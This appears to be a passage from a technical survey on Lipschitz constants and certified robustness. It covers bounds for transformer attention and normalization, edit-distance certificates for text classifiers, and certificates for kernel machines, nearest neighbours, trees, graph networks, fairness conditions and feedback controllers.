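The network itself has to keep the tokens bounded. Kim and colleagues point out that the inputs to each attention layer depend on all the layers before it, which complicates any bound. In practice, transformers use layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a token's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. After this step, the token's vector can't be longer than a limit set by the layer's parameters.

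But dividing by the standard deviation can greatly magnify small changes when the coordinates are nearly equal. The vector $(a, -a)$ has mean 0 and standard deviation $|a|$, so normalization turns it into $(1, -1)$ for every positive $a$ and into $(-1, 1)$ for every negative $a$. The output jumps as $a$ passes through zero, so normalization has no Lipschitz constant.

Software avoids dividing by zero by adding a small number $\epsilon$ to the variance. This makes the layer Lipschitz, with a constant of $1/\sqrt\epsilon$ in the $\ell_2$ norm if its learned scale factors are 1. For $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ the constant is 316, and a chain of 24 such layers would contribute a factor of $10^{60}$ to the product bound. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, Kim and colleagues prove a bound of about $D/\sqrt\epsilon$, which they describe as loose, for vectors with $D$ coordinates. For BERT's 768 coordinates, this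 bound is about 243,000 per layer.

A simpler variant, RMSNorm, divides each vector by its length and has the same problem near the zero vector. Castin and colleagues suggest applying their formula with $R = 1$ to bound RMSNorm followed by attention. That bounds only the attention, so the division still needs its own bound.

### Changing the attention formula

Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with a distance. In their L2 attention, the weight of token $j$ for token $i$ is proportional to

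$$\exp\!\big(-\|q_i - k_j\|^2 / \sqrt{k}\,\big) ,$$

where $q_i$ is the query, $k_j$ the key and $k$ their dimension. The query and key matrices must be equal, so that every token is at distance zero from itself and a distant token gets almost no weight. In the two-token example, the slope of the first output with respect to $x$ now never exceeds about 1.3, however large $s$ is. For sequences of $N$ tokens, the Lipschitz bound grows with $\log N$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and with $\sqrt N \log N$ in the $\ell_2$ norm.

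Kim and colleagues tested L2 attention on a small task, predicting the next character of English text. At two layers, the test loss was 1.061 with ordinary attention, 1.168 with L2 attention, and 1.246 when they also divided each L2 attention layer by its Lipschitz bound. Adding layers closed most of the gap. The best losses at any depth were 1.017, 1.008 and 1.029 respectively, but the divided version needed 16 to 18 layers to come close to what ordinary attention reached with six or eight. Ordinary attention failed to train beyond ten layers at a fixed learning rate. The experiment was designed to make attention layers invertible, and Kim and colleagues did not certify any predictions.

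*LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) changes more of the network. It scales queries, keys and values to a length of at most 1, so the attention scores cannot become large. It replaces layer normalization with an operation that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. It also multiplies each block's output by a small factor, initially 0.1 or 0.2, before adding it to the block's input.

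The resulting attention has a Lipschitz bound for a fixed number of tokens $N$, but the bound is large. Scaling a vector to length 1 is steep near zero for the same reason as in layer normalization, so Qi and colleagues also need an $\epsilon$. Their bound grows with $N^2/\sqrt\epsilon$. It is about 200,000 for one layer with 100 tokens, weight matrices of norm 1, no extra scaling and $\epsilon$ as large as 0.01.

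They also guarantee the bound only at the start of training, because nothing limits the weights afterwards. This suits their goal of stable training. One version with 24 million parameters classified 83.5% of ImageNet images correctly, far more than the best LipNeXt, but without any certified radius.

Another option is to keep the formula unchanged and train for smaller slopes. Luo and colleagues describe JaSMin, a 2025 method by Yudin and colleagues that penalizes the Jacobian of the softmax inside each attention head. This Jacobian has norm $1/2$ when two tokens share the weight equally and 0 when one token has all of it. Yudin and colleagues' bound on a head's slope applies at one input, so a certificate would also have to cover every other input in the ball.

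### Capping the weights throughout training

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), Newhouse, Hess and colleagues trained transformers whose Lipschitz bound holds at every training step. They removed layer normalization and divided the GELU activation by its maximum slope.

They also made two changes from a 2024 design by Large and colleagues. In an ordinary residual block, adding the input back can double the constant each time. With $N$ layers, they instead take the average

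$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x + \frac1N\,\text{block}(x) ,$$

which has constant 1 if the block does. In attention, they divide the dot products by the dimension $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$. If the coordinates of each query and key have a root mean square (RMS) of at most 1, a dot product is at most $d$, so the scores stay between $-1$ and 1.

"Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants" caps the norm of each weight matrix at a chosen value after every training step. One of its methods, the spectral soft cap, replaces each singular value $\sigma$ with $\sigma - \alpha\sigma^3$ and then applies $\sigma + \alpha\sigma^3$ to the result. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a singular value of 1 shrinks to 0.973, while one of 0.1 hardly changes. The cap works because the training uses Muon, an optimizer whose updates have a known spectral norm, so $\alpha$ can be chosen to cancel the most that one update could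 add.

To bound the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, they first bound how large the token vectors can become in each layer, because attention's Lipschitz constant depends on their size. They then combine the layers' constants. They measure distance as the largest RMS change in any one token.

A small model with two million parameters, trained on Shakespeare's plays, predicted the next character with 60% accuracy and had a Lipschitz bound below 2. Its loss of 1.29 was better than a published baseline's 1.47, although Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not have been tuned carefully.

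The results were much worse for models with 145 million parameters trained on internet text. The table gives the share of next tokens predicted correctly and the largest activation seen on a batch of 393,000 tokens.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer design | $10^{130}$ | 30.1% | 61 |
| Weight norms capped at 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
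| Weight norms capped at 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Weight norms capped at 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 160 |

The last model needed four times as much training text as the baseline to match its accuracy. Its bound is useless for certification because dividing a margin of 10 by $10^{264}$ gives a radius of $10^{-263}$.

Newhouse and colleagues suspect that the bound is very loose, since the activations stay small. This is weak evidence, because a function can have small outputs and still be steep. They leave tighter methods such as LipSDP to future work. Even the bound of 10 doesn't give a certified radius without the margins. They report no certified accuracy for the language models, and they ran attacks only on a small image classifier.

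Work since then has mostly extended the theory. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) uses the fact that Muon with weight decay $\lambda$ limits every weight norm to about $1/\lambda$, or to its initial value if that is larger. A step of size $\eta$ adds at most $\eta$ to the norm $w$, and the decay removes $\lambda\eta w$, so growth stops at $w = 1/\lambda$. These limits give a product bound without an extra capping step, but with $\lambda = 0.1$ each layer's limit is 10, so the bound for twelve layers is $10^{12}$.

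In *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) build each transformer block as a small step of gradient descent, which makes the network Lipschitz by construction. They prove that such transformers can approximate any function in a suitable Lipschitz-constrained class, with a guarantee that does not depend on the number of tokens. The theorem does not show that training will find an accurate network.

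### Choosing a distance between texts

Text, unlike a pixel value, cannot change by arbitrarily small amounts, so the easiest way to get a continuous input is to measure distance after the model has turned the text into vectors. *WARP* (2026), a method for correcting a text transformer's mistakes by changing an inner layer, does this with the margin certificate of Tsuzuku and colleagues. It needs a Lipschitz bound only for the part of the network after that layer, so it avoids the problem of bounding attention. However, the certified ball surrounds the inner vector, and without a Lipschitz constant for the earlier layers, the certificate does not show which changes to the text keep the vector inside that ball.

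Some small edits also produce large distances between vectors. Moving the first letter of "stable" to the end gives "tables", which has a different letter in all six positions. The Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. For these two words it is 2. Luo and colleagues note that this distance satisfies all the axioms of a metric, so the definition of a Lipschitz constant applies to it directly.

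*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) computes Lipschitz constants for small text classifiers. Its method, LipsLev, works on networks that turn each character into a vector, apply convolutions and ReLU, add up the results over all positions and compute the class scores. Inside the network, LipsLev compares sequences of vectors using a generalized edit distance. Inserting or deleting a vector adds its length to the total, and replacing one vector with another adds the distance between them.

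Each layer has a simple bound in this distance. For the first step it is the length of the longest character vector or the largest distance between two of them, whichever is greater. A convolution applies a matrix $K_i$ at each position $i$ of its filter, and every input vector passes through each of these matrices once, so the bound is the sum of their norms. For classes $y$ and $j$, the last layer contributes the norm of the difference between their weight vectors. The product $G_{yj}$ of these numbers limits how far one edit can move the gap between the two scores, and the certified radius is

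$$\min_{j \ne y} \left\lfloor \frac{F_y - F_j}{G_{yj}} \right\rfloor ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. A gap of 2.3 with $G_{yj} = 1$ certifies two edits.

Dividing each layer by its Lipschitz bound during training makes the network 1-Lipschitz. Without this constraint, networks of the same design classified 86–89% of short film reviews correctly, but LipsLev certified none of those classifications. The constraint lowered accuracy to 63–67%.

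### Results for edit distance

The networks have one convolutional layer with 100 filters and 150 numbers per character, so the largest have about 150,000 convolution weights. The table gives percentages for four collections of text, comparing LipsLev with interval bound propagation (IBP) and with the exact share of texts that the network classifies correctly whichever single edit is made. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that share by trying every edit. The rows use the norm with which LipsLev certified the most texts at one edit.

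| Data set | Accuracy | Exact, 1 edit | IBP, 1 edit | LipsLev, 1 edit | LipsLev, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.8 | 62.1 | 29.1 | 38.8 | 13.9 |
| SST-2 (short film reviews) | 69.7 | 45.2 | 19.0 | 18.7 | 1.8 |
| Fake-News (articles) | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 75.3 |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 74.6 | 67.4 | 61.5 | 31.4 | 5.9 |

The Fake-News test used only 50 articles because the slower methods took over 16 minutes per article, while LipsLev took about a hundredth of a second.

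For a single edit, though, testing every possible edit gives an exact certificate for any model, including a transformer. On AG-News, this takes up to 85,686 evaluations per text. Two edits would take billions, so a Lipschitz bound becomes necessary, but LipsLev's results also fall sharply at that point. On AG-News, it certifies 13.9% of texts at two edits, while 46.5% withstand a strong attack.

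Even a perfect method should not certify every sentence. Replacing one letter turns "the film is not good" into "the film is now good", and a sentiment classifier should change its answer. Longer texts allow more harmless edits. The AG-News texts that LipsLev certified averaged 259 characters, compared with 228 for the rest.

Besides attention, tokenizers make it hard to extend the method to transformers. Most transformers use a tokenizer to group neighbouring characters into tokens before the text reaches the network. A single typing error can split a common word into several unfamiliar tokens, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues know of no way to compute a tokenizer's Lipschitz constant. Feeding a transformer single characters would avoid this problem, but they note that transformers do poorly on character-level classification.

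### What has been certified for large language models

No large language model has a useful Lipschitz certificate for its answers. Luo and colleagues' 2026 survey has a section on certified robustness in language models, but its only example is LipsLev, which uses small convolutional classifiers that do not generate text. The survey lists large architectures such as transformers among the open challenges.

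The existing guarantees for transformers come from other methods and cover classification. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite verifiers from 2020 and 2021 that bound a transformer's scores when an attacker replaces words with synonyms. Randomized smoothing also works for text, with deletions in place of Gaussian noise. *RS-Del* (2023) deletes each element of a sequence at random with probability $p$, classifies many shortened copies and takes a vote. If an attacker replaces $r$ elements, all of them disappear from a copy with probability $p^r$, and what remains could equally have come from the original. The winning class's share of the vote can therefore fall by at most $1 - p^r$. With $p = 0.9$ and a share of 99%, the class keeps its majority after any six replacements.

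*CERT-ED* (2024) applies this approach to text classification, and *AdaptDel* (2025) lets the deletion rate vary. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies classification by large language models against a limited number of changed tokens. These certificates hold with a stated confidence and apply to the vote over many altered copies of the text, not to the model's answer on the original.

A chatbot's reply is harder to certify because it consists of many successive predictions. If the model always picks the most likely next token, each choice is a classification with its own margin, and a Lipschitz bound would guarantee that the whole reply stays the same as long as the prompt changes by less than the smallest certified radius. A single close choice between two synonyms would make this radius tiny, even though either word would do. A more useful guarantee would cover a property of the reply, such as whether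 the model refuses a dangerous request. This requires a score for the property with a known Lipschitz constant with respect to the prompt.

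## How does the argument apply to kernel machines, nearest neighbours, trees and other learned functions?

The margin certificate works for any model that has a score, a distance between inputs and a known Lipschitz constant. A transformer has either no such constant or an enormous one. For several simpler kinds of model, deriving the constant takes only a few lines. Decision trees have no Lipschitz constant, but other methods can find how far an input is from the decision boundary.

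### Linear models and kernel machines

Two-class logistic regression and linear support vector machines use a linear score $w^\top x + b$, so their certificates are exact. With $w = (3, 4)$, $b = -5$ and the input $(3, 2)$, the score is 12 and its Lipschitz constant is $\|w\|_2 = 5$, so the certified $\ell_2$ radius is $12/5 = 2.4$. Moving the input by that distance in the direction of $-w$ gives $(1.56,\ 0.08)$, where the score is zero.

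Kernel machines are linear too, but in a different space. A kernel $k(x, x')$ measures how similar two inputs are, and the machine's score is a weighted sum of similarities to stored examples:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x_i, x) .$$

Behind every kernel is a feature map $\varphi$, which sends each input to a vector, often with infinitely many coordinates. The kernel $k(x, x')$ is the inner product of $\varphi(x)$ and $\varphi(x')$. The score is therefore the inner product of $\varphi(x)$ with the fixed vector $\sum_i \alpha_i \varphi(x_i)$, whose length is the function's norm, $\|f\|_k$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

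$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \|f\|_k\, \|\varphi(x) - \varphi(x')\| \le \|f\|_k\, \mathrm{Lip}(\varphi)\, \|x - x'\| .$$

For the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\|x - x'\|^2 / 2\sigma^2)$, two inputs at distance $r$ have feature vectors whose squared distance is $2 - 2\exp(-r^2/2\sigma^2)$. This is at most $r^2/\sigma^2$, and the ratio of the two approaches 1 as $r$ goes to 0, so the feature map's smallest Lipschitz constant is $1/\sigma$.

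For example, when $\sigma = 1$, the kernel machine $f(x) = k(0, x) - k(2, x)$, which stores two examples, has norm $\sqrt{2 - 2e^{-2}} \approx 1.32$. Its score at $x = 0$ is 0.865, so the certified radius there, the score divided by the norm, is about 0.66. The boundary is at $x = 1$, so the true distance is 1.

The norm also limits how large such a radius can be. Every feature vector of the Gaussian kernel has length 1, so $|f(x)|$ is at most $\|f\|_k$, and the radius $\sigma |f(x)| / \|f\|_k$ is at most $\sigma$. Unless the machine adds an offset to its score, this method cannot certify a disturbance larger than the kernel's width, however large the score is.

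One can also bound the sum term by term. The steepest slope of a single Gaussian bump is about $0.607/\sigma$, so $0.607 \sum_i |\alpha_i| / \sigma$ is another Lipschitz bound. In the example this bound is 1.21, the smallest of the constants, which gives a radius of 0.71. With thousands of stored examples whose contributions largely cancel, the norm usually gives the better bound. Both bounds are valid, so one can use the smaller.

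Not every kernel has a Lipschitz feature map. *Lipschitz bounds for integral kernels* (Reverdi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a kernel that depends only on $x - x'$, how sharply the kernel curves at its peak determines the feature map's Lipschitz constant. For the Matérn kernels, a family with a smoothness setting $\nu$, the constant at width 1 is $\sqrt{\nu/(\nu - 1)}$ if $\nu > 1$, which gives 1.73 for $\nu = 3/2$. If $\nu \le 1$, the feature map is not Lipschitz.

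The Laplace kernel $e^{-\|x - x'\|}$ has a corner at its peak, so two inputs a small distance $r$ apart have feature vectors about $\sqrt{2r}$ apart. The ratio of these distances, $\sqrt{2/r}$, grows without limit as $r$ shrinks, even though the kernel's value never changes by more than the distance $x$ moves. Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, warns that a Lipschitz kernel does not guarantee that every function in its reproducing kernel Hilbert space is Lipschitz. A Laplace machine with finitely many stored examples still has $\sum_i |\alpha_i|$ as a Lipschitz constant, but a small norm no longer guarantees a small constant.

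Reverdi and colleagues also study networks with one infinitely wide hidden layer of random ReLU neurons, where training adjusts only the output weights. If the random weights have standard deviation $\gamma$ and the biases are symmetric around zero, the feature map's Lipschitz constant is $\gamma/\sqrt{2}$, while the usual layer-by-layer bound is $\gamma$. Their simulations suggest that the constant for wide finite networks also approaches $\gamma/\sqrt{2}$, but they do not prove this.

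### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process treats an unknown function as random. It uses a kernel and noisy measurements to compute a prediction $m(x)$ and a standard deviation $s(x)$ for every input $x$. The prediction is a kernel machine, so the certificates above apply to it. *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2019) instead uses Lipschitz constants to bound how far the prediction can be from the true function.

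They lay a grid of $M$ points over the region of interest so that every input is within $\tau$ of a grid point. At a single point, the error follows a bell curve. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, it stays below $\sqrt{\beta}$ standard deviations at all $M$ points, where $\beta = 2\ln(M/\delta)$. Between grid points, the true function moves by at most $L_f \tau$ and the prediction by at most $L_m \tau$. If $\omega(\tau)$ limits how much the standard deviation can change over the same distance, then for every $x$ in the region

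$$|f(x) - m(x)| \le \sqrt{\beta}\, s(x) + (L_m + L_f)\,\tau + \sqrt{\beta}\,\omega(\tau) .$$

A finer grid shrinks the last two terms and barely affects the first. For a square with sides of length 10 and $\delta = 0.01$, the multiplier $\sqrt\beta$ is about 6.1 at $\tau = 0.01$ and 9.6 at $\tau = 10^{-8}$. A loose Lipschitz constant therefore does little harm here when the grid is fine, unlike in a certified radius. In one simulation, Lederer and colleagues derived a value of $L_f$ from the kernel that was 10 to 100 times too large, but the excess hardly mattered with $\tau = 10^{-8}$.

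The multiplier loosens the bound more, since 2.6 standard deviations would be enough for 99% confidence at a single input. The stated probability also holds only if the kernel is right, because the proof assumes the true function is a random draw from the Gaussian process.

### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and gives each new input the label of the closest example. Distances can serve as its scores, since it has no trained score. The distance from $x$ to a set of points has Lipschitz constant 1, because moving $x$ by $r$ changes its distance to every point by at most $r$.

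Let $d_{\text{own}}$ be the distance to the nearest example of the predicted class and $d_{\text{rival}}$ the distance to the nearest example of any other class. After a disturbance of size $r$, the first is at most $d_{\text{own}} + r$ and the second at least $d_{\text{rival}} - r$. The prediction is therefore safe for every disturbance smaller than

$$\frac{d_{\text{rival}} - d_{\text{own}}}{2} .$$

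With distances of 3 and 5, the radius is 1. *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier* (Hagai and Weiss, 2024) proves this for the $\ell_2$ norm, but the argument uses only the triangle inequality, so it works for any metric.

The argument also extends to a vote among several neighbours. With two classes and three neighbours, the predicted class wins if its second-nearest example is closer to the input than the other class's second-nearest. The distance from the input to a class's second-nearest example also has Lipschitz constant 1, so half the difference between these two distances is again a certified radius.

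In the $\ell_2$ norm, geometry gives a larger radius. An input $x$ is closer to a rival example $b$ than to an own-class example $a$ only beyond the plane halfway between them, which lies at distance

$$\frac{\|x - b\|^2 - \|x - a\|^2}{2\,\|a - b\|}$$

from $x$. For distances of 3 and 5 this is 1 if $a$ and $b$ lie in opposite directions from $x$, 1.37 if the directions are at right angles, and 4 if they coincide. The triangle inequality allows for the worst arrangement, so its radius is never larger than the one from the planes.

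Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, compute the exact distance. The inputs whose nearest example is $b$ form a region with flat sides, and finding the region's closest point to $x$ is a convex problem solvable in polynomial time. An MNIST digit has about 54,000 rival examples, each with its own convex problem, but quick tests based on the plane formula eliminate all but two or three. Over 100 digits, the exact radius averaged 1.491 and the bound from the planes averaged 1.370.

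A nearest-neighbour classifier can be certified exactly in under two seconds per MNIST digit, whereas exact certification is NP-hard for ReLU networks. Wang and colleagues report that, at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1, 72.9% of digits were both correctly classified and certified, while an attack reduced an ordinary convolutional network's accuracy to 18.3%. The weakness of nearest neighbours is their accuracy. SortNet, a Lipschitz network built for this norm, certifies 93.4% of digits at three times that radius, and Wang and colleagues concede that nearest neighbours make too many mistakes to compete on harder datasets such as CIFAR-10.

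Hagai and Weiss are more optimistic. They note that adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of disturbance used in training. They took a network trained against $\ell_\infty$ disturbances of $8/255$ and attacked it with $\ell_2$ disturbances as large, in $\ell_2$ norm, as the largest of these. Fewer than 5% of images withstood the attack. They describe the change in disturbance as slight, but for a CIFAR-10 image this $\ell_2$ radius is about 1.74, over three times the 0.5 used in standard tests. They also prove that nearest neighbours become fully robust on new images if the classes are well separated and the number of training examples goes to infinity. The proof needs every new image to have a nearly identical training image, which no real collection of photographs comes close to providing.

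The choice of distance matters as much as the method. *Provably Robust Metric Learning* (2020) learns a distance that stretches some directions of the input space more than others, guided by a lower bound on the certified radius. If the largest stretch is threefold, a radius of 1 in the learned distance guarantees a radius of only $1/3$ in $\ell_2$. *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) replaces the training set with a few representative points per class and also certifies in LPIPS, a distance that compares images by the inner activations of a trained network. LPIPS is meant to match human judgement of similarity better than pixel differences do.

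### Hypervector classifiers

A hypervector classifier encodes an input as a vector with thousands of entries and compares it with one prototype per class, usually the sum of that class's encoded training examples. Ge and Parhi (2020), in *Classification using Hyperdimensional Computing*, recommend the method for small, low-power devices. If similarity is an inner product, the lead of class 1 over class 2 is $\langle c_1 - c_2, \varphi(x) \rangle$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the prototypes and $\varphi$ is the encoder. The lead has the Lipschitz constant $\alpha \|c_1 - c_2\|$, where $\alpha$ is the encoder's constant. *Lipschitz-based robustness estimation for hyperdimensional learning* (2025) derives this formula but finds $\alpha$ by a local search, which may return too small a value, so its radii are estimates. Its main encoder, $e^{iMx}$ with a random matrix $M$, doesn't need the search.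 An entry $e^{i\theta}$ never moves further than $\theta$ does, so the spectral norm of $M$ is a valid $\alpha$. If that norm is 100, the prototypes are 60 apart and the lead is 3,000, the radius is $3{,}000 / (100 \times 60) = 0.5$. To save memory, many designs round each entry to its sign. These encoders have no Lipschitz constant, because an entry jumps from $-1$ to 1 at a threshold. *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* (2020) shows that the share of signs that differ between two inputs is roughly proportional to the angle between them, but leaves open the question of robustness to input disturbances.

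### Decision trees and forests

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether $x_1$ is at most 2, and returns the value stored at the leaf the input reaches. Its output is constant except for jumps at the thresholds, so it has no Lipschitz constant. However, the inputs that reach each leaf form a box, and the distance from a point to a box is easy to compute. The distance to the nearest box with a different label is the exact radius within which the label cannot change.

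Suppose a tree returns class B if $x_1 > 2$ and $x_2 > 5$, and class A otherwise. The input $(1, 3)$ has to move by 1 in the first coordinate and by 2 in the second to reach the region where the tree returns B. The radius is 2 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$ in the $\ell_2$ norm.

Forests add up the outputs of many trees, and the trees' boxes overlap in too many combinations to check. Wang and colleagues cite a 2016 proof by Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph that finding the smallest successful disturbance is NP-hard for such ensembles. We can quickly compute a lower bound on the forest's output by finding, for each tree, the lowest score among the leaves that a disturbance up to $r$ can reach, and adding these minima. If the total is still positive, no disturbance up to $r$ can change the prediction.

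This bound can be too pessimistic, because a single input may not be able to reach the worst leaves of different trees. Suppose one tree returns $-1$ when $x > 2$ and 2 otherwise, and another returns $-1$ when $x < 0$ and 2 otherwise. Their sum is never below 1, so the prediction is the same everywhere. But for the input $x = 1$ and $r = 1.5$, adding the two minima gives $-2$.

Randomized smoothing also works for forests, because it needs only their predictions.

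### Graph networks

Graph networks take graphs as input, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Each node has a feature vector, and each layer adds up the vectors of a node's neighbours, multiplies the sum by a weight matrix $W$ and applies an activation. If only the features change, the composition rule still applies. For an activation with constant 1, the layer's constant is at most $\|A\|_2 \|W\|_2$, where $A$ is the matrix that records which nodes are connected. If the graph is a single hub joined to 100 other nodes, with no other edges, $\|A\|_2$ is 10.

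If the edges can change too, the result depends on how one measures the distance between two graphs. If the distance is the number of edges that differ, no Lipschitz constant holds for all node vectors. Removing an edge between two nodes whose vectors have length $R$ removes a vector of that length from each of two sums, for a combined change of $\sqrt2\,R$.

Chuang and Jegelka (2022) defined a distance between graphs that fits the way graph neural networks compute. For each node, they draw a tree of its neighbours, their neighbours and so on. The distance between two graphs is the smallest total difference over all matchings between their trees. The network's output changes by at most this distance times a product of layer constants. A hexagon and two separate triangles are at distance zero if all their nodes have the same features, because every node in both graphs has two neighbours, each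 with two neighbours of its own. The network gives both graphs the same output, so the certificate is correct, but a chemist might want different outputs for them.

### Fairness as a Lipschitz condition

In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Dwork and colleagues use the same inequality to define fairness to individuals: people who are similar for the purpose at hand should have similar chances of each outcome. If a lender's model approves applicant $x$ with probability $p(x)$, the condition is

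$$|p(x) - p(x')| \le d(x, x') ,$$

where $d$ measures how different two applicants are. If two applicants are 0.05 apart, their chances may differ by at most five percentage points. A model that only ever answers yes or no can meet the condition only if every approved applicant is at least 1 away from every rejected one, which is why the definition uses probabilities.

If the distance $d$ ignores postcodes, two applicants who differ only in their postcode are at distance zero and must have the same chance. The choice of $d$ therefore determines which differences between people may affect their chances, and *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) calls a careful choice crucial.

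*Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) raises practical objections to the Lipschitz condition. The condition rules out even small jumps in the output, it covers every possible input, including those that don't matter in practice, and checking one decision may mean comparing it with all others. A network with a known Lipschitz constant avoids those comparisons because the condition then holds for all pairs. But this works only if $d$ is a norm for which someone can bound the constant, and a fair distance between people may not be such a norm.

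Fairness to individuals does not guarantee that two groups have the same average outcome. To see how far the averages can differ, pair the members of one group with members of the other. If $f$ has constant $L$, the outputs in each pair differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the two people, so the averages differ by at most $L$ times the average distance. The best pairing makes that average distance as small as possible, and the minimum is the Wasserstein distance $W$, also called the earth mover's distance. For groups with distributions $P$ and $Q$,

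$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_P f - \mathbb{E}_Q f\,\big| \le L\, W(P, Q) .$$

Some Lipschitz functions come arbitrarily close to this limit. This is why, as *Fairness Through Awareness* shows, the Lipschitz condition ensures similar average outcomes if and only if the earth mover's distance between the groups is small. If the groups are 0.3 apart, a lender can satisfy the condition and still approve one group up to 30 percentage points more often. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) relaxes the individual condition to let the model treat the same features differently in different groups, which makes equal averages possible.

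### When the data change

The inequality for two groups also applies when the data change after training, with $P$ as the distribution of the training data and $Q$ as the distribution of the data in use. If an ageing camera moves images by 0.2 on average, a score with $L = 3$ changes by at most 0.6 on average.

This limits the average score but not the accuracy, because a small change in the score can flip a label. Certified radii fill this gap. If the average movement is $W$, at most a share $W/\varepsilon$ of the images can move further than $\varepsilon$. All the others keep their predictions if their radius exceeds $\varepsilon$, so

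$$\text{accuracy on } Q \;\ge\; \mathrm{CRA}(\varepsilon) - \frac{W}{\varepsilon} ,$$

provided that $W$ comes from pairing images with the same true label. For the LipNeXt network with a CRA of 73.2% on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 36/255$, an average movement of 0.014 could not push accuracy below about 63%.

Finding $W$ is the hard part. Even two samples of photographs from the same source look far apart, because few images in one sample have a close match in the other, so an estimate from samples can be far too large. The bound is more useful when the cause of the change is known and limits how far each image can move, as with a sensor whose noise level the manufacturer has measured.

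## What does the constant guarantee for controllers and for whole regions of inputs?

Unlike a classifier's output, a controller's action changes the next input it receives, so an early error can affect every later step. Let $f$ compute a system's next state from its current one, and let $L$ be a Lipschitz constant of $f$. By the composition rule, two starting states at distance $d$ are at most $L^t d$ apart after $t$ steps. Over 50 steps, $L = 1.1$ allows the distance to grow by a factor of about 117, while $L = 0.9$ guarantees that it shrinks to at most about 0.005 of its original size.

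Models also make new errors as they run. If each step adds an error of up to $e$, the total from these errors after $t$ steps is at most

$$e\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{t-1}) .$$

For $L = 1.1$ this bound is about $1{,}164\,e$ after 50 steps, but for $L = 0.9$ it never exceeds $10\,e$. Kuang and colleagues recommend a constant of at most 1 for learned dynamical systems because such functions are stable when iterated. At exactly 1, old errors cannot grow but may never fade, so new ones can add up without limit.

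The same problem arises in image reconstruction, where some methods apply a learned denoiser repeatedly. *Dynamical systems-based neural networks with increased robustness* (2024), an article from the European Consortium for Mathematics in Industry, compares two denoisers that both perform well. When applied repeatedly, DnCNN, which has no guarantee, diverges, while the other network, which has a provable guarantee, converges.

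### The contraction theorem

Suppose $f$ maps a closed region into itself and has a constant $L < 1$ there. Banach's contraction theorem states that exactly one point $x^*$ in the region satisfies $f(x^*) = x^*$, and that every path converges to it. There cannot be two such points, because $f$ would have to bring them closer together while leaving both in place. The theorem also gives a way to estimate the remaining distance from a single step:

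$$\|x - x^*\| \le \frac{\|x - f(x)\|}{1 - L} .$$

With $L = 0.9$, a state that moves by 0.01 in the next step is at most 0.1 from its resting point.

A system can be stable without meeting the theorem's condition. On the interval from 0 to 2, the function $1.5\max(0, x - 1)$ has constant 1.5, yet every path reaches 0 within three steps. The path from 2 goes through 1.5 and 0.75. The function is steep only above 1, and every path leaves that region within two steps. A system with two stable resting points, such as a light switch, cannot meet the condition, because any system that meets it has only one.

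The choice of norm can also hide stability. The matrix

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

has spectral norm 2.12, but repeated multiplication by $B$ eventually shrinks every vector to zero. Starting from $(0, 1)$, the path first grows to $(2, 0.5)$ and later falls through $(1.5, 0.125)$ and $(1, 0.0625)$. If the norm counts the second coordinate eight times as heavily as the first, the constant is only 0.64 and the theorem applies. Finding a suitable norm is often the main work in a contraction proof.

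For systems that change continuously, Bullo, Coogan and colleagues, in *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation*, use a condition on the velocity $F(x)$:

$$\big(F(x) - F(x')\big)^\top (x - x') \le -c\,\|x - x'\|^2 , \qquad c > 0 .$$

Distances between paths then shrink at least as fast as $e^{-ct}$. Unlike a Lipschitz constant, this condition depends on the direction of movement. The velocity $-2x$ meets the condition with $c = 2$, although its Lipschitz constant of 2 alone would allow distances to grow like $e^{2t}$.

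Their tracking theorem covers a moving resting point. If $F$ also has Lipschitz constant $\ell$ in some parameter, and the parameter changes at a speed of at most $v$, the state eventually stays within $\ell v / c^2$ of the resting point. For example, a heater might change the temperature $x$ at a rate of $2(\theta - x)$ degrees per minute, where $\theta$ is the target. Here $c = \ell = 2$, so if the target rises by 0.1 degrees per minute, the bound is 0.05 degrees, which is exactly how far behind the target the temperature settles.

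### A learned controller in a feedback loop

A controller and the physical system it controls form a loop, and each may have its own bound. The gain $G$ of the physical system is a Lipschitz constant for whole signals: it limits how much the measured signal $y$ can change when the control signal $u$ or a disturbance $w$ changes. If the controller computes $u$ from $y$ with Lipschitz constant $L$, two runs with different disturbances satisfy

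$$\|\Delta y\| \le G\,\big(\|\Delta u\| + \|\Delta w\|\big) \le GL\,\|\Delta y\| + G\,\|\Delta w\| .$$

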